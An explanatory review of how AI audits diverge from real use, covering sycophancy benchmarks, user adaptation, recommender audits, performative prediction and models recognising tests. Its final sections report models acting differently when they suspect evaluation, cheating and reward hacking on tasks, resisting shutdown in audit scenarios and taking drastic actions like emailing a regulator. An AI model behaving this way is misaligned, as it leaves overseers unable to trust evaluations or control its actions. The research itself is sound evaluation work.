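Several benchmarks now measure sycophancy over a conversation. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in 390 sycophancy scenarios, each with five user messages and five replies. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review wants help manipulating test data. With an ordinary system prompt, a judge found sycophancy in 26.2 per cent of conversations with Grok 4.6, 27.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, 49.2 per cent with Claude Fable 5.1 and 64.4 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

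These percentages do not estimate how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidates for each scenario and, when only one candidate made another model fail, kept that one.

They also recorded which reply contained the clearest example of each failure. Only 6 per cent of these examples were in the first reply, and the share rose with every reply to 31 per cent in the fifth. This is weaker evidence of accumulation than it looks, because an even spread would still put 80 per cent of examples after the first reply, and the simulated user needs time to apply pressure. One type of failure, an initial judgement that already favours the user, requires no pressure. For this type, 17 per cent of examples were in the first reply, close to the 20 per cent expected from an even spread. The late failures therefore probably result more from the user's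 persistence than from the length of the conversation itself.

An instruction to prioritise accuracy greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight models, from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent in Gemini 3.8 Flash. But in 110 separate scenarios about emotional support, the same instruction raised the share of conversations in which Gemini ignored or distorted what the user had shared from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. An auditor who measured only sycophancy would have missed this effect and recommended the instruction.

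Repeating a conversation often changed the verdict. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran 100 of the sycophancy scenarios three times with each of three models, only 49 to 62 per cent received the same verdict every time, but the overall failure rates moved by three to five points. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from any single conversation in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

A more direct way to isolate the effect of persistence is to copy a conversation and continue it in two ways. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated mental health conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, accessed through their APIs. Twelve clinicians contributed to the design, and the conversations lasted up to 20 exchanges. The two copies were identical until the chatbot refused a request or set a limit. The simulated teenager then accepted this in one copy and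 pushed back in the other.

| Type of failure | Rise after pushback, no added prompt | Rise after pushback, prompt giving the user's age and safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with substance misuse | 11.9 points | 4.0 points |
| Offering a mental health diagnosis | 11.8 points | 9.9 points |
| Giving advice on medication | 9.7 points | 7.7 points |

Here Mock and colleagues can attribute the difference to the teenager's response, because the copies share the same history. But they could make the comparison only when a chatbot set a limit early enough for the teenager to respond. The comparison would leave out a chatbot that agreed to everything from the start, and that chatbot could look unaffected by pressure.

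The headline failure rate, 43.3 per cent without the added prompt, is higher than the rate for a single conversation, because a chatbot counts as failing a safety criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of the copies.

The user in these tests adapts to the chatbot's wording but follows a plan. In *FIGS*, the plan sets out arguments or pressure for each of the user's five messages. In *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians wrote the opening message and decided what the teenager might reveal later. In *SPINE* (2026), conversations last up to 25 turns and each challenge responds to the chatbot's last reply, but the user's role is still to challenge the chatbot. Real people may also change the subject, get bored or come to agree with the chatbot.

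*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) instead uses real users' conversations from WildChat, each two to five turns long, in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one was not. This selection makes the conversations useful for studying late failures, but they cannot show how common such failures are.

Twenty turns has become a common length for test conversations, partly for practical reasons. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) chose it after pilot conversations of 10 to 30 turns mostly converged by about turn 15. That convergence may be specific to two language models talking to each other. But *RealCompanion* (2026) reports that the developers of CompanionBench, a benchmark built from real conversations with companion chatbots, say 20 turns cannot reach the depth of disclosure that develops over a longer relationship.

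### From one conversation to sixty sessions

Tests that span several sessions have mostly examined memory. In these tests, a chatbot receives information about a user and later has to answer questions about it. *RealCompanion* points out that benchmarks built from such questions don't assess whether the chatbot should have brought up the memory at all. For example, someone who mentioned a suicide attempt in March may or may not want to hear about it while planning a holiday in May.

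Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, tested what a chatbot does with its memories after a user has a crisis. They built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 people, who had donated a median of 364 sessions each, and made 1,584 versions by varying the users' tone and knowledge of health. They ran 14,256 simulations, each with 60 sessions between a user and an assistant built on Google's Gemma 4, with a memory system modelled on those of commercial chatbots. Except in control simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The user then either never mentioned it again or returned to it one to three times.

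Min and colleagues, working with mental health professionals, defined four stages of recovery and judged whether advice suited the user's current stage. Encouraging someone to build a long-term routine may be sensible a month after a crisis but premature on the night of it. Breathing exercises may help that night but be too little for someone who is already asking how to find a therapist. A test that scores a single reply without information about the user's stage cannot measure whether the advice is well timed.

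When the user never returned to the crisis, 20.8 per cent of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 14.9 per cent when the user did return to it. To check whether the assistant was always this hasty, Min and colleagues compared advice after a crisis or a return to it with advice from calm parts of the same simulation, leaving out moments when the user was in acute distress. They found that 7.4 per cent of advice after a crisis or a return to it was premature, compared with 2.3 per cent in calm parts. Premature advice was most common when the user's recovery had stalled.

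Advice lagged behind the user's recovery most often after an anxiety crisis. When users did not bring the crisis up again, 41.6 per cent of the advice they received once they were ready for next steps lagged in this way.

The assistant said something the clinicians considered unproductive in only about 1.8 per cent of the sessions assessed. But when users did not return to the crisis, it left out support the clinicians expected in 82.7 per cent of sessions for anxiety, 61.4 per cent for self-harm and 59.3 per cent for suicidal thoughts. Most often it failed to follow up or help plan next steps. An audit that looked only for harmful statements would have given this assistant an excellent score.

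Min and colleagues caution that their results describe how an assistant behaves, not how real users would respond. Language models did the grading, and people checked samples. The assistant was a research system, so the percentages do not apply to ChatGPT or any other product.

The largest simplification is how the simulated users recover. Min and colleagues fixed in advance when each user would return to the crisis, then randomly selected what happened at each return. Half of the returns followed a script of steady recovery, a fifth followed one of stalled recovery, a fifth mixed progress with hopelessness, and a tenth had the user falsely claim to be fine. The researchers chose these proportions themselves rather than estimating them from patients. Although the assistant accumulates memories over the 60 sessions, the effects of its advice on the user don't accumulate. A user who receives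 bad advice in session 31 returns on the same schedule, with the same chance of recovery, as one who receives good advice.

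## How users change once a system is in use

User adaptation is change in how people prompt, trust, check or rely on a system as they gain experience with it. A person who gets poor advice from a chatbot may reword the next question, look the answer up elsewhere or stop asking. If the advice is good, the same person may come back with questions about other parts of life and check the answers less carefully. These changes can alter a system's effects even when the system stays the same, so an audit that was right at release may be wrong a year later.

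Users adapt to a system in at least four ways. They learn to prompt it, which changes what it produces. They check its output more or less often, which changes how many of its errors do damage. They find new purposes for it, so the auditor's questions no longer match the ones they ask. They ignore it or work around it, in which case the quality of its output may hardly matter.

### Learning to prompt

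Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much of the benefit of a better model depends on users changing their prompts. In December 2023, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly gave each person DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts, and did not tell them which they had. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best fifth of participants earned a bonus. To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and averaged their similarity to the target picture.

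People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, about 0.19 standard deviations, and wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3. Let Q(m, x) be the average similarity that model m achieves with prompts x, where x₂ and x₃ are the prompts written by the two groups. Then

Q(3, x₃) − Q(2, x₂) = [Q(3, x₂) − Q(2, x₂)] + [Q(3, x₃) − Q(3, x₂)].

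Changing the model while keeping the old prompts produced a gain of 0.0084, and changing the prompts added another 0.0079. An auditor who kept using prompts written for DALL-E 2 would therefore have seen only about half the improvement that users got.

The even split depends on the order of the steps, as it did when Raman and colleagues divided up the medical chatbots' lost accuracy. On DALL-E 2, the DALL-E 3 group's prompts did only 0.0020 better than the DALL-E 2 group's own, a difference that could easily be chance. If the prompts change first and the model second, the prompts account for 0.0020 and the model for 0.0144. Long, detailed prompts help only when a model can follow them. The published order, which changes the model first, is still the relevant one for an auditor with ageing prompts.

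GPT-4's automatic rewriting removed 58 per cent of DALL-E 3's advantage, because it often added details or changed what people had asked for. Copying a picture is an unusual task, and the rewriting might have helped someone who wanted an attractive image but had no particular kind in mind.

People will not necessarily put more work into prompts each time models improve. Jahani and colleagues model the quality of a result as 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort spent on prompting. If users maximize this quality minus kx, where k is the burden of each unit of effort, their best choice is x* = ln(θs/k)/(θs). They state that this effort rises with θ, but in their formula it does so only while θs is below about 2.7 times k. Above that point, the best effort falls as the model improves, because less careful prompts are enough to get a good result. With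 s = 1 and k = 0.1, for example, raising θ from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the best effort from about 3.5 to 2.6. The experiment by Jahani and colleagues covered a single upgrade, between two image models that are now old, so it can't show whether users of current chatbots put more or less effort into prompts than before.

### Trusting and checking

People may also come to accept a system's output because they have seen a lot of it. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, looked for this effect in online advertising. They recruited 402 people to install a browser extension, and 244 completed the two-week study. In the first week, the extension recorded the adverts each person received. In the second, the researchers paired participants at random and showed each the adverts meant for the other.

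On a seven-point scale, participants rated their interest in their own adverts at 3.72 and in their partner's at 2.93. After they had seen their partner's adverts for a week, their interest in such adverts rose by 16.9 per cent, while interest in their own fell by 1.6 per cent. Lam and colleagues conclude that much of the success of targeted advertising may come from repetition.

I would not rest much on that rise.

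In the overall statistical test, the phase of the study affected only how many adverts people recognised, not how interesting they found them. The 16.9 per cent rise comes from a follow-up comparison. No group kept its own adverts for both weeks, so ratings of unfamiliar adverts might have risen in the second survey anyway. The rise is also small, less than half a point from a start of about 2.5, although the paper describes it as more than a point.

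Whether people check a chatbot's answers matters more than whether they warm to an advert. Take an invented example. A model errs in 5 per cent of its answers, and its users check 60 per cent of the answers and catch every error in the ones they check. If e is the error rate and c the share checked, the share of answers containing an error that slips through is

e(1 − c) = 0.05 × 0.40 = 2 per cent.

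After months of mostly good answers, the users check only 20 per cent of answers, so 0.05 × 0.80 = 4 per cent of answers are wrong and go unchecked. That share has doubled although the model hasn't changed, and an audit of the model alone would report a 5 per cent error rate both times.

A better model can leave users worse off if they check its answers less often. If an upgrade cuts the error rate from 5 to 3 per cent but leads users to check 20 per cent of answers instead of 60 per cent, the share of answers with an uncaught error rises from 2 to 2.4 per cent.

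The formula assumes that users check answers at random. With experience they may learn which ones to doubt, for instance by trusting a chatbot's grammar but not its legal citations. If they check only 20 per cent of answers but these contain 70 per cent of the errors, undetected errors make up 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5 per cent of all answers, less than when they checked 60 per cent at random. An auditor therefore needs to know which answers people check, how often they check, and whether they can recognise an error. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people choosing among a chatbot's suggested diagnoses did little better than chance.

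### New purposes

Most public chat logs contain too little of each person's use to show how it develops. In the 4.8-million-conversation version of WildChat, nearly 95 per cent of users had only one conversation. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI, under the right of access in European data protection law, and donate them. The histories contain about 825,000 exchanges from between December 2022 and January 2026. GPT-4o labelled the topics and other features of the conversations.

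The participants' use became more varied, with the average on a standard measure of diversity rising from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the measure uses natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from about three equally common topics to between five and six. Programming's share of conversations was 52 per cent lower with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and the share for mathematics was 36 per cent lower. The share for health was 33 per cent higher, and for mental health 19 per cent higher. An audit designed around the early conversations would have focused much of its testing on programming and mathematics while the share of conversations about health and mental health was growing.

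The share of conversations in which participants took up at least one of the chatbot's suggestions also grew, from about 11 per cent to almost 50. This could happen without participants becoming more deferential, because they are more likely to accept at least one suggestion when the chatbot makes more of them in longer conversations. Over the whole period, ChatGPT made a suggestion in 42.9 per cent of exchanges, and participants followed about 43 per cent of these suggestions. A rise over time in the share of suggestions followed would be better evidence of growing reliance. Chat logs also don't record whether someone checked a suggestion elsewhere before following it.

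The product also changed during these years, so users' adaptation doesn't explain all of this. The share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40 per cent to nearly 70 after GPT-4o arrived with better voice features, and companionship was much more common in spoken exchanges (35.2 per cent) than in others (13.7 per cent). Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so their results describe committed users.

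### Ignoring the system or working around it

In 2020, Pennsylvania introduced a tool to help judges identify defendants who might suit an alternative to prison. It computes a risk score from facts such as age and earlier convictions. If the risk is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on the sentencing form, as a hint that the judge should order a report on the defendant. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges about the tool. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case where it had affected their decision to order a report.

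Some judges thought the tool was useless because they had settled habits about ordering reports. Others did not know where on the form to look, and one called a supervising judge during the interview to ask whether the tool was really in use. Only 17 per cent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, but those who did were probably more interested in such tools than most. The state sentencing commission's figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

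Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited the tool in 2019, before its release. They examined its accuracy and fairness and projected how it would even out the ordering of reports between counties if every judge followed it. Their findings about accuracy may have been sound, but the forecast failed because it depended on how judges used the tool.

Other officials follow a tool selectively. Pruss cites research from Kentucky, where a pretrial release tool was meant to reduce the use of bail. Judges overrode its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and racial disparities grew. Auditing only the tool would have understated the disparity in Kentucky and overstated it in the child welfare case that Harvey and colleagues cite.

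People can also work around a system by corrupting its data. Pruss describes ethnographic studies by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in which police officers and legal professionals feared that new software would monitor their performance. Some stalled, and others manipulated the data to make it useless. An auditor who tested such software only on clean records would miss how it performs on the corrupted data it receives in use.

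### Automated accounts and real viewers on YouTube

Researchers have studied YouTube's recommendations with both automated accounts and records of real viewers, and the results show how much depends on the user's own choices. An automated account, or sock puppet, keeps following a rule the auditor sets in advance, such as always playing the next recommended video, whereas a real viewer may get bored or change their mind.

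Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 such accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each account watched 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum, for 30 seconds each, and then followed YouTube's recommendations. For accounts trained on very right-wing videos, the first recommendation on the homepage was also very right-wing 65.5 per cent of the time. Following the recommendations made the videos only slightly more extreme, from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic supplied at most 2.5 per cent of recommendations, yet more than 32 per cent of the accounts encountered at least one. Both figures can be true because an account that follows 20 recommendations, each with a 2.5 per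 cent chance of coming from such a channel, has a 40 per cent chance of encountering at least one.

These results describe what YouTube offers to an account that accepts everything. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared that with what people choose. It used 125 viewing histories from a large panel of Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then continued with the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three each followed a different rule, choosing the top recommendation beside the video, a random one from the same list, or a random one from the homepage.

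On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 moderate videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the list beside the video, though they lingered on the homepage.

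The two studies appear to disagree about whether YouTube pushes people to extremes because they use different baselines. Suppose a viewer would choose far-right videos half the time without recommendations, and YouTube recommends them a fifth of the time (both figures are invented). The recommendations are more partisan than those shown to a centrist but milder than the viewer's own choices. An auditor needs the comparison with a centrist to learn whether YouTube offers extreme videos, and the comparison with the viewer's own choices to learn whether it makes viewing more extreme.

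The person whose history was copied had already been using YouTube, so earlier recommendations had helped to produce that history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the gap between the copied history and the recommended path as the viewer's preference, because this counts any taste that YouTube had instilled over the years as the viewer's own.

Studies of people have limits as well. *Systematic review*, which covers research on YouTube and problematic content, reports a study in which a browser plug-in recorded what participants watched, and 9.2 per cent of them viewed a video from an extremist channel. Comparing this with the 32 per cent of automated accounts does not show that people resist most of what they are offered, because the lists of channels differ and receiving a recommendation is not the same as watching a video.

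*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 8,883 people used an imitation of YouTube. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos in a row, each from a set of four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, and for others the sides were evenly balanced. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. An automated account could have revealed the change in viewing, but it has no attitudes to measure. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from years of use or on a few susceptible people.

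A more basic weakness of automated accounts is that a platform may not treat them as the auditor intends. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the results had changed significantly. Watching a video now had the strongest effect on later recommendations. But data obtained from TikTok afterwards suggested that the platform may have disregarded the accounts' likes and follows in some tests, so the weak effects measured for those actions may be poor evidence of their effect for real users.

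### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a formal account of systems that change the data they are judged on. Their example is a bank that predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for the model, Z for a case together with its outcome, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss, meaning how badly it does on that case. D(θ) is the distribution of cases once people are living with model θ. The loss that matters after release is the performative risk,

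PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A test before release averages the same loss over cases drawn from an older distribution, D₀. If D₀ differs from D(θ), the distribution of cases once the system is in use, the test can misestimate the average loss in use, even with perfect scoring and unlimited data.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Each coin carries a mark X, which is +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the effect of the mark and ε is the effect of the prediction. If μ and ε are both 0.2 (values chosen here for illustration), coins marked +1 land heads 70 per cent of the time before any model is in use, so the best model has θ = 0.2 and predicts 70 per cent. Once it is released, its predictions raise the true probability to 74 per cent.

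The developer can retrain on the new data, which gives θ = 0.24, but this raises the true share of heads to 74.8 per cent. Further rounds of retraining give 0.248, then 0.2496, and approach 0.25. At that value the model predicts 75 per cent heads, which matches how often the coins land heads, so retraining changes nothing. This model is called a stable point because it is the best one for the data it produces. In general, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε).

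An optimal point is a model with the lowest possible performative risk. In the coin example it lies at μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. That model is overconfident, since it predicts an 83 per cent chance of heads for coins that land heads about 77 per cent of the time. But its more extreme predictions also make the coins more predictable, so its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point. Retraining never reaches the optimal point, because each round fits the latest data without accounting for the model's effect on them.

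| Model | θ | Predicted heads, coins marked +1 | Actual heads after release | Squared error after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on data from before release | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

A test on the old data would have given the first model an error of 0.210, which overestimated its error after release. With ε = −0.2, a prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers another way. The test would still give 0.210, but the error after release would be 0.226, so the test would have underestimated it.

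A system can have low performative risk and still cause harm. For example, a bank whose high interest rates cause the defaults it predicts may predict them very accurately. An auditor who cares about the borrowers has to include their losses in ℓ.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if three conditions hold. The loss must be smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most β times any change in the model or the data. It must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least γ. Finally, the data must not react too strongly to the model. This requires ε < γ/β, where ε now denotes the most that the distribution can shift per unit of change in θ. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.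 For example, if a beach fills up whenever the forecast is "quiet" and empties whenever it is "crowded", a forecaster who retrains on the previous day's crowd will be wrong every day.

Under similar conditions, stable and optimal points lie within a distance proportional to ε/γ of each other, so they are close when people react only weakly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that, in general, a stable model can be far from optimal. A model that no longer changes when retrained may therefore still serve its purpose poorly.

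These theorems do not carry over to chatbots, because the loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters and nobody knows ε for a population of users. More importantly for audits, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same distribution, whenever a company releases it. In the checking example, users gradually stop checking while the model stays the same, so the distribution would also have to depend on time, as D(θ, t). An audit may therefore stop being valid even if the company never updates its model.

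In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose that auditors keep estimating the risk that a system exceeds a stated limit on harm after its release, because user behaviour changes. Before release, an auditor can at least state how users would have to behave to keep the system within that limit. For example, suppose the limit is uncaught errors in 3 per cent of answers, and the model makes errors in 5 per cent. If users choose answers to check at random and catch every error in those answers, they must check at least 40 per cent of all answers.

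## Models that recognise a test

An auditor can copy users' prompts, product and habits and still get a misleading result if the model reacts to signs of testing, as an employer might after spotting a fake résumé. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that this awareness compromises the conclusions people draw from evaluations unless testers counter it.

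Recognition distorts a result only if it also changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r when it treats a situation as real and at rate s when it treats it as a test. If it treats a share q of test cases and a share q′ of real cases as tests, and the cases are otherwise alike, then

test rate − real rate = (q − q′)(s − r).

In an invented example, a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it believes it is in real use and 2 per cent of the time when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real use for a test, it will misbehave 3.6 per cent of the time in the audit and 9.6 per cent of the time with real users. If it misbehaved equally often under both beliefs, the audit would be accurate even if the model recognised every test. A model may also act on its recognition without stating it, or state it without acting on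 it, so researchers need separate evidence that the model can recognise tests, that it says when it does, and that recognition changes its behaviour.

### Telling tests from real use

The evidence that models can recognise a test is strong. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge transcripts from a pool of 413 tests and 333 real sessions. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript about whether it came from a test, and the share of "test" answers became the transcript's score. The probability that a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 0.5. The newest model in each company's family did best.

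These figures depend partly on the transcripts used. Which model produced a real transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, and every judge rated the real transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Li and colleagues correct for this effect, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

Models can easily recognise conventional tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py made many of the tests recognisable.

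*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B could separate test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) found that this internal distinction grew predictably with size across 15 models. But such a classifier may be detecting something as simple as exam formatting, and its success does not show that the model uses the information.

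### Stating it

Models can identify a test far more often than they mention one. When asked about transcripts from a set of tests for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task), GPT-5.2 classified every one as a test. Williams and colleagues found that its written reasoning had mentioned being evaluated in only 1.2 per cent of those transcripts. The figure was 26.8 per cent in tests for scheming and 0.018 per cent in real conversations.

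The rate at which models say they are being tested varies between models and can change during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that it rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the 2026 system card released with Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more of these statements than in earlier models. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo Research in its reasoning when that evaluation group tested it.

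If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is poor evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal signals indicated recognition in 6.8 per cent of conversation turns, but the model also said so in only 0.3 per cent of turns. In another 0.8 per cent, the model mentioned a test although its internal signals had not indicated recognition, so measuring those signals misses cases too.

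A model can continue to behave differently in tests after its reasoning stops mentioning them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints, which label the kind of data a program handles, more often in apparent tests. In the main model, they replaced the parts of its reasoning that mentioned a test until they could detect none. A gap of 7.0 per cent between tests and apparent real use remained, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3 per cent. Because they had trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

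### Acting on it

To show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary the recognition and keep the task the same. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research did this. Covert behaviour increased when they suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. For that model, at least, a test that it recognised would have understated its covert behaviour.

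Other studies find little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models' statements about being tested hardly affected their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five had rates of compliance with requests that differed by more than 1 per cent between the two settings.

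The conflict may partly come from what a model infers from a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six of their models succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations, so the tests understated their performance. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective changed its results substantially, with correct and incorrect objectives having opposite effects. For example, an agent told that a test measures persistence may continue despite a warning it would otherwise obey.

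In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a task designed to tempt models into cheating. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of runs, down from 34 per cent without it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 per cent to 53 per cent. The line also hints at the test's objective, so recognising a test may not explain the whole drop. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the large drop for Fable 5.2 suggests that findings from 2025 may not hold for current models.

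Anthropic scores audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, and a score of 6 or more means that internal signals connect the model's recognition of the test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But the system card offers little or no estimate of how the choices changed, and the scores would be the same whether recognition made a model more careful or more reckless. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

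### Watched people and watched models

Researchers compare test recognition in models to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is studying them. The effect is named after a factory near Chicago where output reportedly rose during experiments on working conditions, though later analysts have doubted that the original data show such an effect. The comparison is a useful warning because measuring behaviour can change the result in both cases.

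The comparison with observed factory workers fails in other respects. A worker who notices an observer is still making real telephone parts, whereas a model that recognises a test may treat its actions as having no consequences. Li and colleagues point out that this could make the model behave worse. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model will behave better in a test it recognises than in real use.

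A person can usually see whether an observer is present, but a model has only its input to go on. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. It was especially likely to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. A real user with an unusual or alarming problem may therefore get the behaviour the model shows in tests.

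An auditor can rerun a model from the same point after adding or removing a clue that it is being tested. This is an advantage over researchers who observe workers, since they cannot put a worker back into the same moment without the observer.

### How automated audits score realism

Many auditors now let a language model run the whole test. In Petri, a widely used tool for this, an auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the output of any software that the target model tries to use. A judge model then grades the transcript. The judge can rate realism from 1 to 10, or look for statements about being tested, but neither measure is very reliable. Kissane and colleagues instead show a judge the audit next to a real transcript and ask which is the test. They repeat this with N real transcripts and compute

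realism win rate = (pairs in which the judge takes the audit for the real one) / N.

An audit that fools the judge in 5 of 20 pairs scores 25 per cent. Audits indistinguishable from real sessions would average about 50 per cent, provided the real sessions were of a similar kind. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted statements as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and this kind of prompted comparison as closer to an upper bound. The q in the formula above probably lies between the two.

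Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. This raised the average win rate in reward-hacking audits from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent but did not significantly change Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the same materials left the win rate near zero because the story itself made the test recognisable. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0 per cent, and then adding the materials raised it to 19.3 per cent.

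*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that suspicion caused by the task matters less than suspicion caused by a fake environment, if the same tasks occur in real use. The model would then be suspicious in real use too, so q and q′ would rise together. This argument hardly applies to an audit of shutdown, because few users ever stage a shutdown.

More realism can also change what an audit measures. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the target model criticise the auditor's moves and choose the most realistic. The rate at which models failed to pick out the audit rose from 10 to 26 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1 to 6 per cent for GPT-5.5. Concerning behaviour increased in three of the four models but fell in GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier misbehaviour had been drastic action, such as emailing a regulator. The more realistic audits no longer created the situations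 that triggered such action, so the lower score does not show that GPT-5.5 would now behave safely in them.

### Giving the auditor a real codebase

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much an audit's result depends on what the auditor model has read. It used Petri to audit coding agents for reward hacking, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions. Some auditors received nothing extra, some received a real open-source codebase, and others received transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark, along with the benchmark's abstract. Each combination had about 20 audits, which a panel of three judge models scored from 1 to 10.

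| Auditor and target | Hacking score, nothing extra | With codebase | With transcripts | Realism, nothing extra → codebase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 6.3 → 7.5 |
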